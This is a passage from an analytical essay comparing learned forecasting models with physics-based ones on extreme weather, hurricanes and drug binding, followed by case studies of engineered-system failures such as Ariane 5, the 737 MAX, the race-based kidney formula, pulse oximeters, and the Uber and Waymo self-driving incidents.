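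The study's definition of a record is broad, though. An unusually warm January afternoon counts as much as a deadly heatwave in July, and a single heatwave counts once for every grid cell and time it affects. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) includes comments from two researchers who did not take part in the study. Leonardo Olivetti says the three learned models belong to an older generation, and Kyle Hilburn notes that the study didn't cover extreme rainfall. Zhang and colleagues left rain out because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases.

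Most newer learned models are probabilistic and produce many possible forecasts instead of one. Zhang and colleagues expect these models to have similar trouble with record-breaking events because they train on the same data, but didn't test any.

### Hurricane tracks in 2025

The evidence from hurricanes points the other way. The NHC scores forecasts by their skill, the percentage by which they improve on a simple baseline:

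skill = 100 × (*e_b* − *e_f*)/*e_b*

where *e_f* is the error of the forecast and *e_b* that of the baseline. For a storm's track, the baseline uses only the storm's current motion and the habits of past storms. In 2025, the NHC's official Atlantic forecasts two days ahead were wrong by about 99 km on average, with a skill of 72%. The baseline must therefore have been wrong by about 350 km.

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model slightly beat the official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The main American physics-based model, the GFS, was among the least skilful, especially at longer lead times. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model beat both the official forecasts and every method of combining several models from 48 to 120 hours ahead.

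Not all the physics-based models did badly. ECMWF's ranked in the middle in the Atlantic for forecasts up to 72 hours ahead, but its skill was close to DeepMind's at four and five days. The gap between the two physics-based models shows how much the result of a comparison depends on which one is used. The comparisons exclude the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific because DeepMind's model wasn't available for those storms.

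The 2025 season was the first in which NHC forecasters used learned models to prepare the official forecast, so the forecast that DeepMind's model beat wasn't fully independent of learned models either. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) still describes the official forecast as more skilful than any individual model, which doesn't match the NHC's track results for 2025.

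Results were closer for intensity, the strength of a storm's winds. In the Atlantic, which had three hurricanes of Category 5, the strongest class, DeepMind's model was about as skilful as the official forecast at most lead times. The official forecast did better at 12 and 96 hours. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model was the best individual model up to 48 hours, but physics-based models designed for hurricanes did better at longer lead times.

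### The 2026 season

DeepMind's model forecast storm tracks even better in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the NHC, for storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. The model's five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts. The model and the official forecasts were about equally accurate on intensity, where both were beaten by HCCA, a method that combines several models and corrects their past biases.

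Franklin's figures are preliminary and omit ECMWF's model, which was the strongest physics-based model at long range in the Atlantic the year before. They also probably describe mainly Pacific storms. WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026) describes the most active season on record in the eastern and central Pacific combined, while NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named storms and one hurricane in the Atlantic.

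Learned models did strikingly well on Isaias, the one Atlantic hurricane, which came ashore at Destin, Florida, on 9 October. Three days earlier, DeepMind's model had predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*). The American and European physics-based systems put the landfall too far west and at least a day too late. Learned models from ECMWF and the American weather service also predicted the track clearly better than their physics-based counterparts. The analysis is preliminary and covers only one storm, but the success of these other learned models makes it less likely that DeepMind's success comes from a peculiarity of its model.

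Average error also doesn't measure how much a forecast changes from one run to the next, which matters for evacuations. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in 2026, DeepMind's model had the most accurate track overall, but its forecasts jumped around between runs, while the official forecast moved steadily east. According to Local 10, NHC forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy for this steadiness because officials find it hard to plan around a forecast that changes every six hours.

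### Three newer models on 178 cyclones

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) examines whether newer learned models handle extremes better. It covers 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. The learned models are GenCast and FGN from Google DeepMind, and FourCastNet 3 from NVIDIA. The paper compares them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of about 50 forecasts that start from slightly different states to show the range of possible outcomes.

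The researchers converted each model's predicted positions into a probability map and scored the probability density where the storm actually went. An ensemble scores higher when its predictions cluster near the storm's actual path, whereas the average of its tracks might run between two likely paths and match neither. They could compare all the models on 106 of the older storms and 41 of the newer ones.

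| Storms | Model | Storms on which it beat the physics-based ensemble | Forecasts in which the storm appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | GenCast | 68% | 74.9% |
| 2021–2023 | FourCastNet 3 | 58% | 73.5% |
| 2021–2023 | Physics-based ensemble | – | 72.4% |
| 2025 | FGN | about 90% | 78.9% |
| 2025 | GenCast, operational version | 78% | 78.0% |
| 2025 | Physics-based ensemble | – | 66.2% |

Judging by the average scores, FGN typically placed about 2.5 times as much probability density on the true position as the physics-based ensemble did in 2025. GenCast's advantage in the earlier period was only about 20%. Chalumeau and colleagues could not explain why the physics-based ensemble produced fewer of the 2025 storms, so part of the apparent progress may be due to that ensemble doing worse than usual by chance.

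Selecting only storms that really formed raises the forecaster's dilemma again. The test would not penalize a model that falsely predicted cyclones in calm weather, because it included no calm weather. The track scores avoid some of this problem, since a model still has to put the storm in the right place, but the last column of the table doesn't.

The learned models, FGN and GenCast, usually underestimated the strongest winds in the 2025 storms, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. Their developers trained both networks on ERA5 and then fine-tuned them on ECMWF's more recent operational data, in which cyclones are stronger, but the forecast storms still resembled those in ERA5. FGN nevertheless placed the regions of strongest wind more accurately than the physics-based ensemble.

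Chalumeau and colleagues also checked whether FGN's cyclones had stronger winds when the pressure at their centres was lower, as real cyclones do. FGN's training scored each quantity at each place separately, so it did not directly reward getting this relationship right. Even so, the rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 in FGN's storms and −0.88 in the reference data. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that FGN learned a mechanism. Their caution is reasonable, because the network that predicted orbits did so without learning gravity.

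### Storms missing from the training data

The networks had not been trained on hurricanes since 2025, but their training data did include earlier strong hurricanes. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all Category 3 to 5 cyclones from the ERA5 dataset and used the rest to train versions of FourCastNet, an earlier NVIDIA model. These versions could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms and underestimated their intensity.

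They then removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, such as the North Atlantic. This network had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned about strong storms from other oceans. So a network may be able to forecast an event that is new to a region if it has trained on similar events elsewhere, but an event stronger than any in the data set is much harder to forecast.

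The rainfall that flooded Dubai in April 2024 was unprecedented there, but GraphCast predicted it well. Zhang and colleagues mention this as a sign that neural networks may generalise to new events that resemble past extremes in other regions.

If GraphCast predicted Dubai's rain by applying what it had learned from other places, its errors on heat records are more puzzling. Those records were local, and a temperature that breaks the May record in Siberia is ordinary in many other places. GraphCast should therefore have been able to predict many of the record temperatures in the same way, yet it underestimated heat records in nearly every region. One possible reason is that a storm can have much the same structure in two places, while the temperature near the ground depends on local soil, altitude and season. Dubai is also a single event, and a model can get one event right by luck.

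### Which results really conflict

GraphCast can beat HRES over a whole year and still lose to it on record-breaking weather, because records are so rare. Good cyclone track forecasts are also weak evidence that a network can forecast conditions outside its training distribution. ETV Bharat explains that broad air currents determine where a cyclone goes, while small-scale processes near its core determine its strength. A hurricane of record strength may therefore be moving through ordinary currents, of which the network's training data contains thousands of examples.

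Results on storm strength seem to conflict. DeepMind's hurricane model matched the official intensity forecasts in two seasons, but ECMWF's learned model, according to Local 10, did worse than a simple climatology forecast. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) report that learned weather models persistently tend to make storms too weak.

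The training data probably explain much of the difference. ETV Bharat reports that DeepMind trained its hurricane model on global weather data and on records of close to 5,000 past storms, including their observed strength. A network trained only on ERA5 learns from storms whose winds are too weak. The source of this hidden data bias is partly known, so developers can address it. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a simple correction that reduced its learned model's intensity error by a factor of three when applied to the storms of 2025. So far, the correction works only for the centre's single forecast, not its ensemble.

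However, ERA5's errors alone seem unlikely to explain the gap on record-breaking heat. HRES also outperformed a version of GraphCast fine-tuned on ECMWF's operational data when Zhang and colleagues took the records from those data.

Two benchmarks produce different rankings even for tracks. In TCBench, a January 2026 benchmark described by Chalumeau and colleagues, an American physics-based ensemble outperformed the learned ensembles tested. The two benchmarks used different models, seasons and scoring, so both rankings can be correct. But they show that learned models do not always predict tracks better than physics-based ones, and that a claim about "AI" or "physics" needs to name the models.

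The older networks' results fit well with Cox's view that the lead of learned systems should shrink or reverse on cases unlike their training data. We can't tell from the hurricane results whether the newer models still have this problem, because the Category 5 hurricanes of 2025 were extreme but within the range of the historical record. The most useful test still missing is to run the newest learned models on the records that Zhang and colleagues collected.

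### Forecasts from both

Forecasters at the NHC can use learned and physics-based models together. The center's director, Michael Brennan, says in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that they use a blend of the best models because every storm is difficult in a different way. Averaging forecasts helps when their errors differ. If two forecasts each have a typical error of 100 km and their errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of about 71 km. Averaging gains nothing if the errors are always the same. Since the learned models tested on records often erred together, adding a physics-based model to one of them should usually help more than adding another learned model of similar accuracy.

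Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told KJZZ that forecasters are uneasy about DeepMind's model because they like to know why a model gets the right answer, and he doesn't know why this one does. Forecasters use it anyway because they can check its forecasts against every storm. Physics-based models need this check too. The GFS and ECMWF's model both solve equations for the same atmosphere, but nobody could have told from the equations alone how far apart their hurricane forecasts would be in 2025.

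Other hybrids put physics and learning into one program. Google's NeuralGCM, which Kochkov and colleagues introduced in 2024, solves the equations for large-scale air movements and uses a neural network for clouds and other processes too small for its grid. They trained the whole system together, so the network learned corrections that work with the equations. NeuralGCM matched learned models on forecasts of one to ten days and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of up to 15 days. It could also simulate several decades of climate when given the sea temperatures, but Kochkov and colleagues reported that it did not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. The equations for large-scale motion did not prevent this failure because the neural network still depended on past conditions.

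A third arrangement uses a network to select which physics-based simulations to continue. To estimate how often an extreme heatwave occurs, researchers normally need simulations at least ten times as long as the interval between such heatwaves. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, ran 400 simulations of one summer in parallel in a simplified climate model. At intervals, a fast network trained on 100 years of the model's output forecast which simulations were heading towards a heatwave. The method then copied those simulations and stopped others. It corrects for the copying, so it can still be used to estimate how likely each heatwave would have been without it.

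The combined method accurately estimated the frequency of heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years in France and the American Midwest. The same number of ordinary simulations did so only for heatwaves as rare as about once in 50 years. For the rarest events, the combined method needed up to about a hundred times less computation than ordinary simulation.

Lancelin and colleagues also had the network generate 50,000 summers by itself, and it got the frequency wrong even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade. So a network can be good enough to rank simulations but too inaccurate to replace them. In the combined method, a poor ranking wastes computing time and makes the estimate less precise, but the equations still produce every heatwave counted in the estimate. The results apply to heatwaves in the simplified model, however, and the researchers did not test how well that model represents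 rare heat in the real world.

Physics-based models can also provide training data for learned ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest using climate models to simulate plausible extremes that have never happened. Sun and colleagues' results support this idea, because FourCastNet did much better on strong cyclones when its training data included some. A network trained on simulated extremes would depend even more on the physics-based model being right about them.

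### Whether a drug still fits

Biologists have also compared the two approaches on predicting how a small molecule, such as a drug, attaches to a protein. Older docking programs try many positions and score each one with a formula for attraction, repulsion and fit. AlphaFold 3, a learned system that Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs introduced in 2024, predicts the protein's shape and the molecule's position together, an approach called co-folding. Its developers reported that it placed molecules considerably more accurately than leading docking programs.

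In 2025, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill tested whether the predictions of AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems follow the physics of binding. They took a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and altered the amino acids that hold it in place. In one test, they replaced these with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the binding. In another, they used a bulky amino acid that fills the space where ATP normally sits. The systems still tended to place ATP in its usual position, sometimes with physically impossible overlaps between atoms.

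The researchers altered the proteins in ways that should affect how ATP binds, but the predictions stayed much the same. This suggests that the systems partly reproduce where ATP sits in similar proteins instead of calculating what holds it there. The overlapping atoms are the best evidence, because they are clearly wrong even without an experiment. The other predictions are harder to judge, because nobody had measured whether ATP binds to the altered proteins, and the systems have to place the molecule somewhere even if it would not bind.

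The alterations were also far more drastic than most differences between natural proteins, so they don't show that AlphaFold 3 is unreliable for the proteins biologists usually study. The result matters more for predicting whether a mutation will stop a drug from working, because a system that keeps the drug in place however the pocket changes can't predict that.

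## Failures of engineered systems whose assumptions could be read

Engineers who design rockets or certify airliners can check their models against outcomes far less often than weather forecasters, who find out within days whether a model was right. The engineers therefore rely more on people reading the assumptions before anything flies. Inquiries and medical studies describe several systems that failed even though their assumptions were written down. These cases can show what readers missed, but not how often reading the assumptions prevents a failure, because nobody holds inquiries into systems that worked.

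### A number too large for Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in two identical units, one active and one backup, that measured the rocket's movements. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

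One part of that software aligned the sensors before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This let Ariane 4's engineers resume an interrupted countdown without a new alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would use the same software.

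During those seconds the software calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity, and converted it to a 16-bit integer, a format whose largest value is 32,767. On Ariane 4 the quantity stayed below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the quantity exceeded it. The conversion failed and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

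Engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail, and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Partners at several levels of the project agreed to this, but the source code contained no justification for it, and the Board called the assumption "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so someone reading only the specification couldn't have compared the limit with the new flight path.

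In machine learning terms, this was a distribution shift. Years of successful Ariane 4 flights were good evidence that the code worked on Ariane 4, but not that it would work on Ariane 5. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 accelerations would have exposed the fault even if nobody had read the code. The project had planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations, but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because it considered the units already qualified.

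The investigators found the cause quickly. They recovered both units, read their memories, examined the code and reproduced the failure in simulation. The Board reported on 19 July, 45 days after the launch, and ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) presented the findings to the public four days later. The Board recommended switching off the alignment function after lift-off, adding trajectory data to the specifications, and having outsiders review the substance of the arguments. It also told the project to list and check every implicit assumption in the flight software.

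### The 737 MAX and the pilots Boeing assumed

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up at steep angles. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS acted on a high reading from just one. If the pilots countered the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

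On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS moved the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, the sensors on an Ethiopian Airlines flight differed by 59 degrees, and 157 people died.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* reports that Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, act against it immediately, and need no exceptional skill or strength to do so. On this basis Boeing classed a false activation of MCAS as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

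That classification affected how much protection the design needed. Under the usual targets, a major failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. Engineers check such targets with a fault tree, which starts from the hazard and works down to the failures that could cause it. If either of two failures is enough, their probabilities add. If both must happen and they are independent, the probabilities multiply. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours. One sensor then meets the target for a major failure but misses the catastrophic target by a factor of 10,000. Two independent sensors that must agree would both be wrong in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. So the assumption about pilots helped to justify relying on one sensor. (Ariane 5's two units show the limits of multiplying. They ran the same software,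 so their failures weren't independent.)

Boeing tested the assumption by putting pilots in a simulator with the nose-down movement that MCAS would produce, but it didn't simulate the faulty sensor behind that movement. On the accident flights, the sensor's false reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews therefore had to sort out several apparent problems instead of the one the test pilots faced.

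Some evidence supported the assumption. On the Lion Air plane's previous flight, with the same fault, the captain switched off the automatic trim and the crew landed safely. But Boeing also had evidence against it. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes how a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

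The FAA could read the assumptions and accepted them. They were consistent with its guidance, and Boeing used them for all its aircraft models. The NTSB criticised that guidance for allowing such assumptions without clear direction on how to apply them. Airline pilots could not object to what Boeing expected of them, because Boeing had left a description of MCAS out of their manuals.

Within about two weeks of the first crash, Boeing and the FAA had told airlines that a false sensor reading could push the nose down repeatedly. They reminded pilots of the existing emergency procedure, which relied on much the same assumption about pilots as the system's design. The planes kept flying, and the second crash came four months later, even though the mechanism was known.

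The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors. Shepardson (2019) reports that it can't operate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and can operate only once unless the problem has completely gone away. The 5.5-degree limit would have kept it off on both accident flights. The FAA allowed the plane back into service in November 2020.

### The race coefficient in a kidney formula

An assumption can also be in plain view of everyone who uses it. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood that the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring it directly is slow, so they usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. From 2009 many laboratories used the CKD-EPI equation:

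eGFR = 141 × min(*S*/κ, 1)^α × max(*S*/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

*S* is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. Researchers fitted the equation by regression to data from patients whose GFR had been measured, so it is a learned system, but people can read it. In those data, Black participants had a higher measured GFR than others with the same creatinine. Researchers suggested as an explanation that Black people have more muscle on average, and muscle produces creatinine. Critics replied that the evidence for this was weak and that race, a social category, is a poor substitute for measuring muscle.

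For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.4, *S*/κ is 3.78 and the formula gives 141 × 0.2005 × 0.656 = 18.5. If his record says he is Black, the result is 18.5 × 1.159 = 21.5. In the United States, adults can start accumulating waiting time for a donated kidney once their estimate is 20 or lower, so the same blood test would qualify him if he were white but not if he were Black. As a Black patient, he would qualify only once his unadjusted estimate fell to 17.3. If it fell by 3 a year, reaching 17.3 would take about 11 months longer than reaching 20.

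The published formula included the coefficient, and many laboratory reports printed separate results for Black patients. Laboratories had used a similar multiplier since 1999. Some hospitals began dropping the multiplier in 2017, and in September 2021 a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended a new equation without race. Lesley Inker and colleagues developed that equation and compared the alternatives with measured GFR. The table gives each alternative's median error beside its estimate for the 60-year-old man.

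| Equation | Estimate if Black | Estimate if not | Median error, Black participants | Median error, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with coefficient | 21.5 | 18.5 | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, coefficient deleted | 18.5 | 18.5 | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Simply deleting the coefficient would have made the estimates for Black participants less accurate. The 2021 equation has errors of similar size for both groups, in opposite directions. The old equation was more accurate than the new one for people who weren't Black, so the change was both a correction and a decision about what kind of error is acceptable. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the race-free estimates more accurate and is probably the better long-term remedy.

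In 2022, the American transplant network stopped hospitals from using race-based estimates. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to look for Black patients on the waiting list who would have qualified earlier under a race-free formula, and to credit those patients with the lost time. By spring 2024, more than 14,000 patients had received credit, about two years on average.

This repair was fairly easy because the formula was readable. A hospital could take a creatinine result from years before, recalculate the estimate without the coefficient, and find the date when the patient should have joined the list. But doctors had been able to read the formula for more than twenty years without rejecting the coefficient. They recognised the asthma rule as dangerous as soon as they read it, whereas the coefficient came with a biological explanation that many of them believed.

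### Light through a finger

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates what percentage of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. It relies on the Beer–Lambert law for light passing through an absorbing substance:

*I* = *I*₀ e^(−ε*cl*)

*I*₀ is the light that enters, *I* the light that comes out, *c* the concentration of the substance, *l* the length of the path and ε how strongly the substance absorbs that colour. Blood rich in oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared than blood without it, so the device uses both. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the finger, which gives each signal a small pulsing part on top of a steady part. The device calculates

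*R* = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

A common textbook approximation for the saturation is 110 − 25*R*, so *R* = 0.5 means 97.5%.

In this simple theory, skin colour shouldn't matter. If pigment absorbs half of the red light, the pulsing and steady red signals both halve and *R* stays the same, so someone who read only the derivation would see no reason to worry. But a real finger scatters light, and the device's lamps emit a range of wavelengths that pigment doesn't absorb equally. The theory therefore isn't accurate enough on its own, and manufacturers have to calibrate their devices. Healthy volunteers breathe air with less oxygen, researchers measure the oxygen in their arterial blood, and the manufacturer fits a curve from *R* to saturation. If few of the volunteers have dark skin, the calibration data has a hidden bias and the curve may be wrong for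 people with dark skin, even though the device is based on a law of physics.

Michael Sjoding and colleagues measured the effect by race at the University of Michigan in 2020. When the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, the arterial test showed less than 88% in 11.7% of measurements for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. HealthDay's *Fingertip Blood Oxygen Monitors Are Less Accurate For People Of Color* (2026) describes a British study of five devices with more than 900 intensive care patients. All five gave higher readings for patients with darker skin, by up to 1.5 percentage points on average. With a 1.5-point error, a patient at 91% would get a reading of 92.5%, just above the 92% at which the researchers said someone should go to an emergency department. The British researchers measured skin tone with an instrument, so their result is better evidence about pigment than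 a comparison by race.

Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* says this problem with pulse oximeters was first reported nearly 40 years ago. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended including people with darker skin in tests of the devices. Sleep Review reports that researchers later searched the FDA's public clearance summaries for 17 terms about race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. A manufacturer may have run a suitable test without mentioning it, but doctors couldn't tell that from the summary.

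The FDA's latest guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends clinical tests with at least 150 participants, instead of 10, across a range of skin tones. It is still a draft and would not be binding even when final. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists finishing it among the agency's second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA expects that some oximeters already on sale could meet the new criteria without significant changes. Those models mainly lacked published evidence that they worked on dark skin.

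### Learned perception and written rules in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car combined learned perception software, which classified the objects its sensors detected, with written rules that used the classifications to predict where each object would go and to decide when to brake.

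The NTSB found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. Even with the system's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, the car needed about 41 metres to stop. But the system classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the classification changed, a rule discarded her earlier positions, so the system could no longer tell from her track that she was crossing. Another rule treated unknown objects as stationary. If the system classified an object as a bicycle in a traffic lane, it could predict that the object would follow the lane.

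*Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes an earlier NTSB document as saying the design included no "consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (WNYC). According to the more precise final report, the system assigned no expected destination to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but could still predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so the rule that discarded her positions probably mattered more.

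The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Another rule then suppressed braking for one second, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system also wasn't designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash it couldn't avoid. Uber relied on the human operator to take over, but the system didn't alert her when the suppression began, and she was watching a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, but it also blamed Uber for failing to guard against the well-known tendency of people to pay less attention when they monitor automated systems.

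Uber's engineers could read all of these rules, but hardly anyone else had reason to. Arizona had no safety review for such tests, and federal self-assessments were voluntary. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, and that it had cut the crew from two operators to one less than five months before the crash. The unit had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests.

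The NTSB published the main facts about the braking within about two months of the crash, but adopted its final report only after 20 months. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when a crash was unavoidable. It also restored the factory-fitted braking and the second operator. According to Fortune, Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber's estimate suggests that changing the written rules could have saved Herzberg even if the perception software had stayed unreliable.

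### Robotaxis in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed a recall with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on 19 November 2026, after a collision at an intersection where police were directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports Waymo's account that the car had followed an officer's directions, and that something then temporarily hid the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* adds that the car had stopped as instructed, but moved forward once passing traffic blocked its view.

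Uber's software had discarded information about a pedestrian, and Waymo's car apparently stopped following an earlier instruction. The resemblance may be superficial, because these accounts don't identify which part of the software failed. Waymo's car may have lacked a rule for an officer who disappears from view, or a learned component may have classified the intersection as clear.

The same uncertainty affects a longer investigation into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus showing red lights, and Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars in December 2025 because they could slow or stop for such a bus and then drive past it. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened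 after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. More than a year after its first investigation, NHTSA was still trying to find the causes of the later incidents.

Human error caused at least one of Waymo's school bus violations. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop signs. The procedure relied on the assistant answering correctly, much as Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly. Five other vehicles passed the bus. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying that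 human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year, so the robotaxis may still be better than the average driver.

NHTSA's recall notices explain little compared with the Ariane report, in which the Board could name the variable, the conversion and the reason nobody had protected it. One notice (NHTSA, 2026) describes software that may let a car slow down and then drive into standing water, and another (NHTSA, 2026) describes software that may let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone. Waymo's engineers may know more than the notices contain. But recalls in both June and November concerned closed lanes, and California barred the cars from its freeways in between, so limiting where the cars could drive had not been enough.

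### Assumptions that people could inspect and assumptions they did inspect

Readable assumptions protect people only if somebody compares them with the conditions in which the system will operate. Different people on the Ariane 5 project knew the software limit and the trajectory, but nobody compared the two. Boeing and the FAA examined the assumption about pilots, and Boeing examined it again when it extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, but each time the test left out the alarms that made the real situation confusing.

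The 737 MAX is the strongest evidence here against Rudin's position, because the faulty assumption was in the documents all along and the regulator had accepted it. Ariane 5 is weaker evidence, because outside reviewers could hardly have found the assumption. Rudin might reply that she recommends models small enough for one person to understand, such as a three-line rule list, and that an airliner's safety documents are not comparable. But the kidney equation fits on one line, and doctors understood exactly what the coefficient did while disagreeing about whether it should be there.

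Being able to read the assumptions helped more after the failures than before them. Investigators could point to a particular assumption, and engineers could change it without rebuilding everything else. Hospitals could work out what each patient had lost. Learned systems sometimes allow an equally precise repair, as when Obermeyer and colleagues replaced the cost label, but that fault also lay in a choice that people had made and could describe.

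Reviewers catch many faults before they cause an accident. The Ariane Board wrote that the review process in a programme like Ariane successfully handles thousands of problems and potential failures. Nobody has a comparable count for learned systems, so accident reports can't show whether review prevents more accidents in engineered systems or in learned ones.

### What safety engineering adds

Safety engineers try not to depend on someone happening to notice a bad assumption. They write requirements, which state what a system must do and under what conditions. They do a hazard analysis, asking what could go wrong, how serious it would be and what could cause it. Besides fault trees, they use failure modes and effects analysis, in which they start from each part and work out how its failure would affect the system. They then link each hazard to a requirement, each requirement to the code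 that meets it, and the code to a test, a practice called traceability.

Ariane 5's trajectory was left out of the requirements early on, so no test had to cover it. Boeing's process was more complete, but it started from a hazard rating that was too mild, so every later step could be correct and still provide too little protection.

Much of this applies to learned components. Even if engineers don't know why a classifier relabels an object, they can check how the rest of the car will respond when it does. For Uber's car, that check would have led them to the rule that discarded an object's earlier positions. The NTSB found that Uber lacked ways of assessing such risks. Engineers can also limit where a system operates, or add an emergency brake that doesn't depend on the classifier.

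Traceability is much harder to achieve for the learned part of a system. A requirement to recognise people pushing bicycles at night doesn't correspond to any particular weights in a network. Developers can instead link the requirement to training examples and test cases. These links show that the developers considered the situation, but they don't show what the network learned from the examples, and it may still have learned to rely on street lamps.

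Testing alone can't easily show that a system's failure rate is very low. If a system fails with probability *p* in each hour, the chance of *n* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% after about 3/*p* hours, so engineers need about that many hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*. For the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, that is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. American roads have roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a robotaxi does at least as well would take about 270 million miles without a death. A large fleet can drive that far, but a software update can change the system that was tested, and the calculation assumes that future roads will be like past ones.

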